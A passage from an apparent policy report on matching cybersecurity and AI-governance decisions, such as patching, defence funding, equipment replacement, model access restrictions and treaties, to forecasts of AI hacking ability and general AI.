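A 10% rule can also fail to set priorities. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. A government that treated all 18 as emergencies would still have to decide which to address first. Saeri and colleagues point out that 10% is only a reference level and small changes in how they defined severity could move some risks across it.

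Early dates are also hard to estimate. In the comments on *AI Risk timelines*, one person puts the chance of general AI before the end of 2035 at less than 1 in 10,000. A system could also meet the Metaculus criteria without being dangerous, so a 10% chance of meeting them isn't a 10% chance of danger. A planner should check how the event is defined and compare several forecasts before spending much money because of an early date.

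### Matching decisions to forecasts

The table applies the notice formula with a lag of four to seven months. The lead times for patching, funding and equipment are rough assumptions, and an operator should replace them with its own figures.

| Decision | Forecast to use | Lead time | Notice needed before the first closed model has the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching and isolating ordinary networks | When open-weight models can attack such networks | 1 to 3 months | None |
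| Patching plants that first have to shut down | When open-weight models can exploit flaws in industrial equipment | 18 months | 11 to 14 months |
| Funding defence | Growth in hacking ability and the lag of open-weight models | 2 years | 17 to 20 months |
| Replacing industrial equipment | Early dates for AI attacks on control systems, plus forecasts of general AI | 10 years | Over 9 years |
| Restricting access to a model | Whether the next model will cross a threshold | A few weeks, if the safeguards exist | A few weeks |
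| International agreements | Specific capabilities for misuse; automated research and general AI for loss of control | Years to decades | Years to decades |

Patching is worthwhile for operators of ordinary networks even if AI stops improving, because attackers already exploit old weaknesses. A forecast is more useful for deciding what to patch first than for deciding whether to patch. For example, operators might start with a particular kind of software if a forecast suggests that open-weight models will soon be good at exploiting it.

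Replacing industrial equipment is harder to plan, because no trend in hacking ability can be trusted to hold for ten years. On most published forecasts, equipment that a utility orders now may still be running after general AI arrives. The utility should therefore prefer protections that work against many kinds of attack, such as manual controls, physical limits on what a machine can do, and separation from other networks. Early forecast dates can help it decide where to replace equipment first, starting with the sites where a failure would do the most harm.

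Governments that fund defence can't assume that AI will become good at defence at the same time as it becomes good at attack. Toner argues, in a point added to the published transcript of her talk, that this is a reason to develop defensive AI now. Waiting for better models and then using them to secure everything might be sensible if AI improved evenly, but defensive skills could be among those that fall behind if it doesn't.

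Access restrictions can take effect within weeks, as they did with Astra, if the developer has already worked on monitoring and limited access. A developer without those systems would need much longer. The lag of open-weight models doesn't give developers more time to prepare, because the restrictions have to be ready when the model is released. Restrictions also gain less time if a competitor has an equally capable model. Epoch AI reports that sceptics of the alarm over Mythos Preview pointed to GPT-5.5, which scored similarly on a range of hacking benchmarks.

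International agreements probably take the longest. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and military confrontation. Governments could at least track a physical material, enriched uranium. For AI, Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* describes an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts that began in October 2019. Its participants have since written essays on whether the two countries could coordinate against misuse by non-state actors, which is still far from a binding treaty.

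An agreement to keep a given level of hacking ability from spreading would become harder to enforce as that ability got cheaper. Toner thinks it is more realistic to limit who can build the biggest computing centres, so an agreement on the largest training runs could last longer. Those limits mainly address the risks of the most advanced systems, so negotiators should look at forecasts of automated research and general AI. Even if talks began at the end of 2026, a treaty that took ten years to negotiate would be finished about four years after October 2032, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system.
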